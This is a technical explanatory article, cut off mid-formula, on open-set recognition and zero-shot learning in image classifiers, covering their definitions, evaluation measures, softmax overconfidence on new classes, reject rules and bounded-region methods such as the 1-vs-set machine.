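# Detecting inputs from new classes in open-set recognition and zero-shot learning

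## Open-set recognition and zero-shot learning: definitions and measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "horse". Engineers usually build one by collecting pictures, labelling each with its class, and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels. This training sets the list of possible answers, but people will eventually give the program a picture of something that is not on the list. Open-set recognition and zero-shot learning are two branches of machine learning that deal with such pictures. In open-set recognition, the classifier should reject the picture as unknown, while in zero-shot learning it should name the picture's class using a description of that class. Both also apply to text and other data, though most of the research concerns images.

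Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on photographs of horses and dogs, and a user gives it a photograph of a zebra. Horse and dog are *known classes* (many papers write *seen classes*) because the training data contain labelled examples of them. Zebra is a *new class*, or *unseen class*, because it has no labelled examples in the training data and appears only when the classifier is in use. The right output for the zebra depends on which task the engineer has set.

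### Four settings

An ordinary classifier is a *closed-set classifier*, which must assign every input to one of its known classes. In a neural network, the last layer gives each class a raw score, the *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. If the only classes are horse and dog, their two numbers sum to one whatever the picture shows, and there is no number for "neither". A zebra has roughly the outline of a horse, so the network might return 0.97 for horse and 0.03 for dog.

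In *open-set recognition*, the classifier must still tell horses from dogs, but it must also reject inputs from new classes, so the right output for the zebra is "unknown". The engineer has no pictures or description of a zebra, and may never have considered that one could appear. Most methods compute a *novelty score*, which should be higher for inputs from new classes, and reject every input whose score exceeds a threshold.

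In *zero-shot learning* the engineer does know which new classes to expect and has a description of each, either a list of attributes (striped, hoofed, has a mane) or a piece of text. In the conventional form of the task, every test picture comes from a new class. A classifier shown a zebra might choose among zebra, okapi and tapir, but "horse", a class from training, is not a possible answer. This makes the task easier than the one a deployed system would face. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, called the assumption restrictive and impractical because one usually doesn't know beforehand whether an input belongs to a known or a new class, and known classes tend to be more common.

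In *generalised zero-shot learning*, test pictures may come from known or new classes, so the system must choose among horse, dog, zebra, okapi and tapir. It can easily mistake a zebra for a horse, because it learned horses from real photographs and has only a description of the zebra. Some systems therefore contain a *gate*, a component that classifies each input as known or new to determine which classifier to use.

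| Setting | Classes that appear in use | Prior information about new classes | Required output | Result for the zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set classification | Known only | None | One of the known classes | "Horse" or "dog", both wrong |
| Open-set recognition | Known and new | None | A known class or "unknown" | "Unknown" |
| Conventional zero-shot learning | New only | A description of each | One of the described new classes | "Zebra", against okapi and tapir |
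| Generalised zero-shot learning | Known and new | A description of each | Any known or described class | "Zebra", against horse as well |

### Origins

Zero-shot learning was first studied under other names. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, wanted a system that could work from a specification of a problem with very few examples or none, and tested the idea on character recognition and a ranking problem in drug discovery. At the same conference, Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, presented "dataless classification" of text. Their program represented each document and category name as a list of weighted Wikipedia articles, then chose the category whose list was closest to the document's. On ten two-way choices between internet newsgroups, such as motorcycles or Microsoft Windows, it reached 85.3% accuracy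 without any labelled documents, compared with 71.7% for a standard classifier trained on ten labelled examples and 92.4% for one trained on a hundred.

The method depended on good category names, and Chang and colleagues edited the names beforehand, for example expanding "mac" to "mac macintosh apple". Every test document belonged to one of the two candidate categories, so the program never had to detect a document that belonged to neither.

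Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues coined the term "zero-shot learning" in *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009), as a play on the older "one-shot learning", which means learning from a single example. Their classifier maps an input to a set of semantic properties, then looks up the best-fitting class in a table of properties. They tested it on brain scans of people thinking about particular words, including words with no scans in the training data. In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling applied the approach to pictures of objects, using yes-or-no attributes as the properties. Palatucci and colleagues did not mix known and new words in one test, and tests in the conventional setting follow the same design.

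Open-set recognition has a separate history that includes early work on face recognition. A camera at a door will mostly record people who are not on the system's list. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, describe an evaluation protocol by Phillips and colleagues in which the system first checks whether a face resembles anyone on its list closely enough, and reports a name only if it does. Scheirer and colleagues first formally defined the general problem in 2013. They sought a classifier that limits both its errors on the training data and its "open space risk", the risk from giving a known-class label to inputs far from any training example.

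### Sorting classes by examples and descriptions

Geng and colleagues relate open-set recognition to zero-shot learning by sorting classes into four kinds, according to what information about them is available during training. The names of the four kinds extend Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns".

- *Known known classes* have labelled examples, and sometimes a description as well. Horse and dog are of this kind.
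- *Known unknown classes* have examples that serve only as negatives. An engineer might collect pictures of empty fields and furniture and label them all "other", without sorting them any further.
- *Unknown known classes* have no examples but do have a description, which Geng and colleagues call side information.
- *Unknown unknown classes* have neither.

The zebra class can belong to any of the four categories, depending on what the engineer has prepared. If she has never considered zebras, the class is an unknown unknown, and the task is open-set recognition. If she writes the description "like a horse, with black and white stripes", it becomes an unknown known, and she can attempt zero-shot learning. If she puts a few zebra photographs in the "other" folder, it is a known unknown. If she provides a properly labelled set of zebra photographs, it is a known known, and the task is ordinary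 classification. Open-set recognition and zero-shot learning therefore differ in the information available before use, and an engineer can sometimes move from the first to the second by writing a one-sentence description.

Geng and colleagues use the term generalised open-set recognition for a task between open-set recognition and zero-shot learning. The engineer has descriptions of only the known classes. Attributes such as "hoofed" also apply to animals outside those classes, so a system could reject a zebra as unknown and still report that it has hooves and a mane.

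The sorting also helps to separate open-set recognition from the reject option, an older technique in which a classifier returns no label when its confidence is low, as it might be for a blurred photograph that could equally be a dog or a foal. The reject option assumes that every input comes from a known class, and as Mahdavi and Carvalho point out, it rejects inputs that are ambiguous between known classes. Open-set recognition rejects inputs that belong to none of them. A zebra with a softmax value of 0.97 for horse is not ambiguous in the older sense, so a reject option would accept it as a horse.

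### Neighbouring tasks

Several other fields with overlapping names study inputs that do not fit the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use four distinctions to put five of these fields into one taxonomy. The task may be to detect a *semantic shift*, where the classes change, or a *covariate shift*, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. The training data may contain one class or several. The system may have to classify the known inputs as well as detect the ones that do not fit, or only detect the latter. It may receive test inputs after training, as usual, or have access to all the inputs from the start.

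*Anomaly detection* means looking for departures from a predefined norm. If the norm is a clean photograph of a horse, a scratched print of a horse is a covariate anomaly, which Yang and colleagues call a sensory anomaly. Surface defects found in factory inspection are also of this kind. If the norm is the class "horse", a zebra is a semantic anomaly.

*One-class novelty detection* is the same problem as semantic anomaly detection with a single normal class. For example, a system trained only on horses reports only whether an input is a horse. Yang and colleagues see the difference mainly as one of attitude, since people who speak of anomalies tend to expect faults or fraud, while those who speak of novelties hope to learn from them. In the multi-class version, the training data contain horses and dogs, but the output is still just "known" or "new". In open-set recognition, the system must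 also tell horses from dogs. Geng and colleagues warn against treating all known classes as one, because the system then discards the information that distinguishes horses from dogs and performs worse.

*Outlier detection* has no separate training stage. For example, someone might have a folder of ten thousand horse pictures, suspect that a few show zebras, and want to find them.

The last term, *out-of-distribution detection*, can refer to detecting any input that differs from the training distribution, whether in class or in something else, such as image style. But most work under this name looks for new classes, and Yang and colleagues consider it the same problem as open-set recognition when the task is image classification. They list some differences in practice. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset, for example treating six handwritten digits as known and the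 other four as new. Out-of-distribution researchers more often treat a whole dataset as known, such as CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, and take new inputs from another dataset, such as the house numbers in SVHN. They are also more willing to train on collected examples of "other" inputs, which open-set researchers avoid because of the theory behind their field.

When a benchmark takes its known and new classes from different datasets, a detector can score well without responding to class. Photographs of house numbers, for example, differ from photographs of animals in background, colour and framing as well as in class. In open-set recognition, a model trained on photographs of horses should still label a charcoal drawing of a horse "horse", and a detector that rejects the drawing has made a mistake. A hospital might want the opposite behaviour from a system that reads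 scans, and Yang and colleagues accept that in such high-risk uses a model should reject anything unlike its training data. If a benchmark rewards both detecting new classes and rejecting any unfamiliar input, its score doesn't show which of the two a detector is doing.

Vision-language models, which train on images paired with text and can compare an image with any written class name, have since changed what counts as "new". The best-known such model, CLIP, trained on so many captioned pictures that some very likely showed zebras, so a definition based on training data no longer works well. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) revised the taxonomy for these models and counts an input as out-of-distribution when it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. If the user names only "horse" and "dog", a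 zebra is new even if the model trained on many pictures of zebras.

They also concluded that open-set recognition had merged into out-of-distribution detection. Among papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that used vision-language models, they counted thirteen on out-of-distribution detection and none on open-set recognition. The count is better evidence of a change in labels than of a change in the problems studied, since they note that the harder out-of-distribution benchmarks divide a single dataset, a practice researchers carried over from open-set recognition.

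### Measures for rejecting new classes

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when "unknown" is a possible answer. If a test set contains ninety zebras, a new class, and ten horses and dogs, which are known classes, a program that answers "unknown" to everything scores 90%. Geng and colleagues reject accuracy for this reason. They also object to how some evaluations compute the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the inputs assigned to a class belong there) and recall (how many of the class's inputs the classifier finds). These evaluations treat all new inputs as one extra class, which credits the classifier with recognising a class that has no training examples and whose members share no defining features. Geng and colleagues prefer a version that averages over known classes only and still counts a zebra accepted as a horse as an error against "horse".

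The most common measure of the novelty score is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn new-class input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly drawn known-class input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but Geng and colleagues remark that a classifier in use has to make decisions, and so someone must set a threshold. AUROC also does not measure how well the classifier tells known classes apart, such as horses and dogs, so papers usually report closed-set accuracy next to it.

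A second common measure is the share of new inputs that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. Lower is better. Detectors with the same AUROC can differ on this measure. For example, a detector might give half of all zebras very high novelty scores and the other half scores distributed exactly like those of ordinary horses. Its AUROC is 75%, and at the 95% setting it accepts 47.5% of the zebras. Another detector whose scores for known and new inputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width can also have an AUROC of 75%, but it accepts about 76% of the zebras.

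Neither number depends on how rare new inputs are. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pictures show zebras and the rest show horses and dogs. A threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs rejects 495 horses and dogs. Even if the system also rejects 80 of the zebras, they make up only 14% of the 575 pictures that someone then has to check.

The *open-set classification rate* measures naming and rejection together. For every threshold, the evaluator plots the share of known inputs that the classifier both accepts and names correctly against the share of new inputs that it accepts. The area under this curve is the score. Yang and colleagues list a version that uses a single point on the curve, such as the rate of correct classification at the threshold where 10% of new inputs are accepted. The drawback is that the curve can never rise above closed-set accuracy. A classifier that names 80% of known inputs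 correctly cannot score above 80%, even with perfect rejection. A researcher can also raise the score by improving the naming of known classes, such as horses and dogs, without rejecting any more inputs from a new class, such as zebras.

*Openness* describes the test instead of the classifier. In the form that Geng and colleagues recommend, it is

$$O^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{train}} + N_{\text{test}}}}$$

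where $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training and $N_{\text{test}}$ the number of classes in testing, known and new together. Two training classes and one added zebra give 10.6%. Six known digits and four new ones give 13.4%, and a closed problem gives zero. Scheirer and colleagues had used the number of classes that the system should recognise in place of $N_{\text{train}}$ in the denominator. Geng and colleagues changed this because a system with ten training classes, of which it should recognise three, and fifteen test classes would get a negative openness, about −5%.

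Within one dataset, openness tracks difficulty. On a set of letters, all eight methods that Geng and colleagues compared got worse as openness rose from zero to 25%. The best method's F-measure fell from 97% to 86%, and the worst's from 82% to 42%. Across datasets, openness is a poor guide to difficulty because it depends on the number of classes and not on how alike they are. In the results that Geng and colleagues collected, the plain softmax score reached an AUROC of 67.7% when six CIFAR-10 classes were known and the other four were new, at an openness of 13.4%. On a variant with four kinds of vehicle as known classes and fifty kinds of animal as new ones, it reached 80.5%. The formula gives that variant an openness of 63% (they print 61.5%, which corresponds to leaving the four known classes out of the test count). The variant was easier despite its much higher openness, presumably because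 few animals look like vehicles.

### Measures for naming new classes

In generalised zero-shot learning, researchers measure accuracy separately on test inputs from known classes ($a$) and new classes ($b$). They usually combine the two in the *harmonic mean*, $2ab/(a+b)$. If a system correctly names 90% of horses and dogs, which are known classes, but only 10% of zebras, okapis and tapirs, which are new, its harmonic mean is 18%, while the ordinary average is 50%. A system that assigns most inputs to known classes therefore gets a low score. The score doesn't show which accuracy is low, since 10% on known classes and 90% on new ones also gives 18%, as does 18% on both. It also weights the two accuracies equally, even if only one picture in a thousand shows an animal from a new class.

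The harmonic mean also depends on a constant that the engineer can subtract from the scores of all known classes. Increasing this constant shifts answers from "horse" towards "zebra" without retraining, and may change the harmonic mean a great deal. The *area under the seen-unseen accuracy curve* removes this dependence. The evaluator varies the constant over its whole range and plots known-class accuracy against new-class accuracy. At one end, the system never answers with a new class, so its accuracy on horses and dogs is that of a closed-set classifier. At the other end, it answers only with new classes, so its accuracy on zebras is that of conventional zero-shot learning.

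A deployed system must run at one point on this curve, and the area does not identify which. The area also depends on both how well the system names classes and how well it detects novelty, though the accuracies at the two ends of the curve help to separate these skills. If those accuracies are 90% and 60%, perfect novelty detection would give an area of 54%, so a system with an area of 30% loses a lot by confusing known classes with new ones. If they are 60% and 50%, the largest possible area is 30%, and a system that reaches it would gain nothing from better novelty detection.

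## Why classes added after training require a novelty judgement

A closed-set classifier trained on horses, dogs and cats mislabels every zebra because "zebra" is not among its outputs. More training pictures of those three animals won't change this. Suppose one input in five comes from a new class. A classifier that labels 99% of known-class inputs correctly then has an overall accuracy of 79%, and one that labels all of them correctly reaches only 80%. Oza and Patel (2019) tested this effect in *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, using COIL-100, a collection of photographs of a hundred objects. An ordinary network scored close to 100% when the test contained only classes from training. When they fixed the number of known classes at fifteen and added up to eighty-five new ones to the test, the network's performance fell significantly.

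An engineer can supply the missing answer by adding an "unknown" output, or by building a "zebra" output from a description. For each input, the system must then choose between answers it learned from examples and answers it did not. Any rule for making this choice sorts inputs into known and new, and a zebra sorted as known cannot get the right answer. Accuracy on new classes therefore cannot exceed the share of new-class inputs sorted as new. Ordinary training does not teach a classifier to do this sorting.

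### What ordinary training estimates

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ a known class, such as horse. Anything that is a horse belongs to a known class, so the probability of "horse" splits into two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

The factor $P(y \mid x, \text{known})$ is the probability that the picture shows a horse, given that it shows a horse, a dog or a cat. The factor $P(\text{known} \mid x)$ is the probability that it shows any of the three. The softmax values for horse, dog and cat always sum to one, so they can only represent $P(y \mid x, \text{known})$.

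*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to explain why classifiers are often overconfident. For a new-class input, the probability that it belongs to any known class might be 0.1, and the probability that it belongs to the best-matching known class 0.09. Both are suitably low, but a closed-set classifier outputs the second divided by the first, which is 0.9.

Training cannot correct this, because every training picture comes from a known class. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class, averaged over the training pictures, and it does not include $P(\text{known} \mid x)$. A separate output trained to estimate that probability could fit the data perfectly by always being 1, since every training example would be labelled "known". Hsu and colleagues conclude that without examples from outside the known classes there is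 no principled way to learn $P(\text{known} \mid x)$, and that a designer has to make assumptions instead.

Bayes' rule makes it clear what is missing. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that come from known classes, then

$$P(\text{known} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, p(x \mid \text{known})}{\pi \, p(x \mid \text{known}) + (1-\pi) \, p(x \mid \text{new})}$$

The training pictures contain information about $p(x \mid \text{known})$, but none about how common new-class inputs will be or what they will look like. The same classifier could be used with a camera in a stable, where a blurred, faintly striped animal is probably a horse in the shade, or on a savannah, where such an animal is probably a zebra.

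### Equal probabilities from unequal matches

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a horse the logits 9 for horse, 5.5 for dog and 5.5 for cat. The softmax value for horse is

$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + 2e^{5.5}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-3.5}} \approx 0.943$$

Now suppose it gives a photograph of a chair, a new class, the logits 0.5, −3 and −3. The chair is a much weaker match for "horse" than the horse was, but the gap between the top logit and the other two is again 3.5. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the softmax value is again 0.943. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) describes this as an extra degree of freedom, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits doesn't affect an ordinary classifier. It doesn't change the training loss either, so the loss doesn't require a chair's logits to be lower overall than a horse's.

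In real networks they are often lower. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) replaces the softmax value with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which still reflects the logits' overall size. This score is the negative of what the paper calls the energy. It is 9.06 for the horse above and 0.56 for the chair. In the paper's example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave one CIFAR-10 picture and one SVHN house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy-based scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

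They chose that pair to illustrate the point, and the averages show a smaller effect. Over six outside datasets, the energy-based score reduced the share of outside inputs accepted at the 95% setting from 51% to 33%, but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise finds that the top logit tends to be higher for known inputs, which is why some detectors use the maximum logit alone as their score. Logit size is therefore a useful clue, though the training objective doesn't guarantee that known inputs will have larger logits.

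It also doesn't help when two pictures produce the same logits. If a zebra produces 9, 5.5 and 5.5, as the horse did, no calculation on those three numbers can separate the two pictures. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of all scores that use only logits, and gives new inputs that resemble known classes as the typical case.

### Chow's reject rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for using a reject option, an idea that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to Chow's 1957 work. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $c$, and a right answer has no loss. If the most probable class has probability $p$, choosing it has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejecting is better when $p < 1-c$.

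With $c = 0.2$, the classifier should answer only when $p$ is at least 0.8. A blurred photograph might have a probability of 0.55 for horse and 0.45 for dog. The expected loss is 0.45 for naming it "horse" and 0.2 for rejecting it, so the rule rejects it. Among all rules with the same error rate, this one rejects the fewest inputs.

Chow assumed that the designer knows all the classes and their probabilities, so the $p$ in his rule is the full probability $P(y \mid x)$. A closed-set classifier instead outputs $P(y \mid x, \text{known})$. For the chair, it outputs 0.943 for "horse", so the rule gives an expected loss of 0.057 and accepts that answer, although the actual loss is 1. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because any threshold high enough to reject the chair also rejects the horse photograph with the same softmax value.

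Chow's rule would handle novelty correctly if it had the right probability. If the engineer knew that $P(\text{known} \mid x)$ was 0.1 for the chair, the product would be 0.094, and the rule would reject the chair. Hsu and colleagues prefer to estimate this product because it can be used both to classify an input and to reject it.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *ambiguity rejection* for rejecting inputs like the blurred photograph and *novelty rejection* for rejecting inputs like the chair. A filter that compares inputs with the training data before the classifier runs can reject novelties, but it has no access to the classifier's predictions, so it cannot detect when they are split between horse and dog. More data also affects the two cases differently, since a few labelled photographs of chairs would make "chair" a known class,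 whereas another thousand photographs of horses and dogs may not help with a picture too blurred to show which animal it is.

A novelty score based on low confidence mixes up the two kinds of rejection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in a thousand classes. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects and have several defensible labels, so the networks are unsure about them even though their classes are known. Confidence-based scores separated these pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks also made the opposite error on photographs of striped textures, which belong to none of the thousand classes. They were as confident about these as about known inputs, and detection was close to chance.

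Those two comparisons isolate cases where the scores should do badly. Li and colleagues also ran broader tests on fourteen networks. At the 95% setting, scores computed from logits accepted over 60% of outside inputs on average. An uninformative score would accept 95%, so confidence evidently carries some information about novelty, but not enough to reject most of the outside inputs in these tests.

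### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks, confidence eventually rises to its maximum, rather than falling, as inputs move far from the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

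If all of a picture's pixel values are multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the input eventually enters and stays in a region that extends to infinity, where each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the leading logit and the others grows without limit, and the top softmax value approaches 1. For example, if the three logits are $2\alpha$, $1.5\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the top softmax value is 0.51 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$.

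The theorem covers almost every starting input. Its only condition is that no two classes have exactly the same linear part within a region, and Hein and colleagues expect practically any trained network to meet it. They add that a reject option cannot catch these inputs, because the confidence is high, and that dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax does not help. A radial basis function network behaves differently because each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, the network gives every class nearly the same probability, or about a third each with three classes.

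Pixel values in real images have a maximum, so $\alpha$ cannot grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the construction on random noise, with networks trained on four image datasets. The median $\alpha$ needed for 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, and at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. So the failure can occur with valid images, though few users will upload scaled noise.

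The theorem matters less for a zebra, which is close to the training data if they include horses. In the same experiments, overconfidence was milder on ordinary photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test pictures, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs from a hundred other classes. The AUROC was about 85% in both comparisons, but at the 95% setting the network accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. Training on noise images as stand-in unknowns lowered confidence on noise to 0.10, the minimum with ten classes, but left it at 0.76 on CIFAR-100.

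### Pooling known and new classes

If the engineer has a description of each new class, she could try to classify inputs without first judging whether they are novel. Zero-shot methods can turn each description into a scoring function, so she could score an input for every class, known and new, and choose the class with the highest score. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo et al., 2016) calls this *direct stacking* and tests it with five zero-shot methods.

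The experiments used two datasets. Animals with Attributes has 40 known and 10 new kinds of animal, and CUB has 150 known and 50 new species of bird. Each method classified the new-class images twice, first with only the new classes as possible answers and then with all classes. It also classified the known-class images twice, first with only the known classes as possible answers and then with all classes. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the result for the restricted set of answers before each arrow and the result for all classes after it.

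| Method | Animals, new classes | Animals, known classes | Birds, new classes | Birds, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1 → 2.4 | 78.5 → 77.9 | 38.8 → 4.0 | 56.0 → 55.1 |
| IAP | 56.3 → 1.7 | 77.3 → 76.8 | 36.5 → 1.0 | 69.6 → 69.4 |
| ConSE | 63.7 → 9.5 | 76.9 → 75.9 | 35.8 → 1.8 | 70.5 → 69.9 |
| SynC, one-versus-other | 70.1 → 0.3 | 67.3 → 67.3 | 53.0 → 8.4 | 67.2 → 66.5 |
| SynC, structured | 73.4 → 0.4 | 81.0 → 81.0 | 54.4 → 13.2 | 73.0 → 72.0 |

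The structured version of SynC, which builds a classifier for each new class from its description, was the best of the five methods at telling the ten new animals apart. When it had to choose among the new and known animals together, its accuracy on the new ones fell from 73.4% to 0.4%, while its accuracy on the 40 known ones stayed at 81.0%. The harmonic mean of these two accuracies is 0.8%. On the birds, the same change lowered its accuracy from 54.4% to 13.2% on new species and by one percentage point on known species.

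Pooling does not change any score, so an image classified correctly among the ten new animals can become misclassified only if one of the 40 known animals scores higher. The whole loss of 73 points therefore comes from new animals mistaken for known ones, and a perfect gate would recover all of it without changing the scoring functions. Chao and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the training data. The scoring functions for known classes never had new-class images as negative examples, so the function for "horse" learned to give low scores to dogs but had no zebra images to learn from. As a result, scores for known classes tend to be higher.

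### Which tasks need the judgement

In conventional zero-shot learning, the engineer guarantees that every test input comes from a new class, so $P(\text{known} \mid x)$ is zero and the classifier does not have to judge whether an input is new. The 73.4% in the table depends on this guarantee.

Generalised zero-shot learning has no such guarantee, so a system for it has to separate known from new in some way. Atzmon and Chechik (2018), in *Adaptive Confidence Smoothing for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, do it explicitly, with a gate. They combine an ordinary classifier for the known classes with a zero-shot classifier for the new ones by the law of total probability:

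$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, \text{known})\,P(\text{known} \mid x) + P(y \mid x, \text{new})\,P(\text{new} \mid x)$$

Suppose the ordinary classifier gives an image a 0.943 probability of being "horse" and the zero-shot classifier gives it a 0.8 probability of being "zebra". If the gate puts the probability of a known class at 0.5, "horse" wins by 0.47 to 0.40. If the gate lowers that probability to 0.4, "zebra" wins by 0.48 to 0.38. The gate can therefore change the answer by itself, yet it has the least to learn from of the three components because there are no new-class images to train it on. Atzmon and Chechik tried existing out-of-distribution detectors as the gate and found them of limited use on the standard zero-shot benchmarks.

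A system can also make the judgement without a gate. Direct stacking returns a new-class name exactly when the highest new-class score exceeds the highest known-class score. Chao and colleagues point out that the difference between these two scores is itself a novelty score. Their remedy, *calibrated stacking*, subtracts a constant from all known-class scores, which amounts to moving the threshold on that difference. The engineer doesn't have to compute the difference or think of the system as a detector. Descriptions make the judgement easier, because stripes can count as evidence for "zebra" as well as against "horse". But the judgement covers only classes that someone has described, so a chair would still be labelled as one of the animals.

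An open-set recognition system has to decide whether an input is unknown based only on how well the input fits the known classes, because it has no "zebra" or "chair" score to compare with the score for "horse". For the chair with logits 0.5, −3 and −3, it has to accept or reject the input using those three numbers or something else it computes from the picture.

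## The view that a classifier must model where its known classes end

A classifier trained to tell horses from dogs learns a boundary between the two, but not where horses end and everything else begins. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), treat this as the main obstacle to rejecting new classes. They argue that an engineer can collect a fair sample of horses but not of everything that isn't a horse, because those things have nothing else in common. She still has no good reason to apply the label "horse" to inputs far from her horse pictures, they argue, so training should penalise a classifier for doing so.

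### Open space risk

Their definition treats each picture as a point. A program takes $d$ measurements from the picture, for example of the directions of edges in each part of it, and these are the point's coordinates. A classifier for the single class "horse" is then a function $f$ that equals 1 wherever the answer is "horse" and 0 everywhere else. Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from all known data *open space*. Let $O$ be the part of it that the classifier labels "horse", and let $S_o$ be a ball large enough to contain both $O$ and all the horse pictures from training. The *open space risk* is

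$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Both integrals are volumes. If the region labelled "horse" has a volume of ten units and nine of those units are far from any training picture, the risk is 0.9.

Far from the data, nothing favours one label over another, so all labels should count as equally likely. A uniform probability cannot extend over an infinite space, because it would not sum to one. Scheirer and colleagues therefore compare volumes, and they present the formula as only one possible choice.

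A classifier that answers "horse" only very close to its training pictures would have no open space risk, but it would miss most other horses. The full objective therefore adds the error on the training data, $R_E$:

$$\arg\min_f \; \{\, R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \,\}$$

The constant $\lambda_r$ weights the training error. The training data include horses and some known non-horses, but only $R_O$ accounts for the unknown classes.

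### Limiting the region of a support vector machine

The standard classifier of the time was the support vector machine (SVM). In its linear form, it places a flat boundary between the positive and negative training examples, with as wide a gap as possible on either side. It labels every input on the horse side "horse", however far the input is from the boundary.

Scheirer and colleagues estimate open space risk with two balls that share a centre, an inner one of radius $r_y$ and an outer one of radius $r_o$. The inner ball contains the training data, and the region between the two balls counts as open space. If the classifier's boundary passes through the centre, the risk is $1-(r_y/r_o)^d$, where $d$ is the number of measurements. When the outer ball is twice as wide as the inner one, the risk is 0.75 for two measurements and 0.999 for ten. One set of their experiments used 3,780 measurements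 per picture, for which the risk is practically 1.

Their remedy, the *1-vs-set machine*, adds a second plane parallel to the first, on the far side of the horses, so that only the slab between the planes is labelled "horse". The second plane starts at the farthest horse in the training data. An optimiser then moves both planes from one training example to the next, weighing training error against a slab version of open space risk whose main terms are

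$$\frac{w}{w_+} + \frac{w_+}{w}$$

Here $w$ is the thickness of the slab and $w_+$ is the thickness needed to hold all the training horses. The sum is lowest, at 2, when $w = w_+$, and rises to 2.5 when $w$ is twice or half of $w_+$. The user can then move each plane a little further in or out, since only the user can judge how many unknown classes to expect.

Scheirer and colleagues put the slab's open space risk at zero, because the share of a ball that a slab of fixed thickness fills approaches zero as the ball grows. But the slab extends infinitely in every direction parallel to its planes. The original formula divides the open space labelled "horse" by all the space labelled "horse". For a thin slab through the centre, it gives about $1-(r_y/r_o)^{d-1}$. With ten measurements that is 0.998, hardly better than the ordinary SVM's 0.999.

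The slab nevertheless helped in their tests, which used training pictures from Caltech 256 and negative test pictures from ImageNet. In the smaller test, each classifier trained on 70 pictures of its own class and 14 from each of five others, then looked for 30 new pictures of its class among 435 from 87 other classes. The 1-vs-set machine had a significantly higher F-measure than linear SVMs in all but one comparison. Its F-measure also fell as the number of negative classes in training dropped from 30 to 3, so the difficulty remained.

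In 2014, Scheirer, Jain and Boult went further and required the probability of a class to fall as an input moves away from the known data. They called this property *compact abating probability* and designed the *Weibull-calibrated SVM* to satisfy it. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes the method's two stages. First, a one-class SVM trained only on horses assesses whether the input lies near them. Then a second SVM, trained on horses and non-horses, gives the probability that the input belongs with the horses and the probability that it does not belong with the known non-horses. The final score is the product of these two probabilities, which the method calculates from raw scores using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Mendes Júnior and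 colleagues point out that only the one-class stage guarantees a bounded region.

They also found a simpler way to get a bounded region. A radial-basis SVM scores an input $x$ by its closeness to training examples $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i y_i \alpha_i e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x\rVert^2} + b$$

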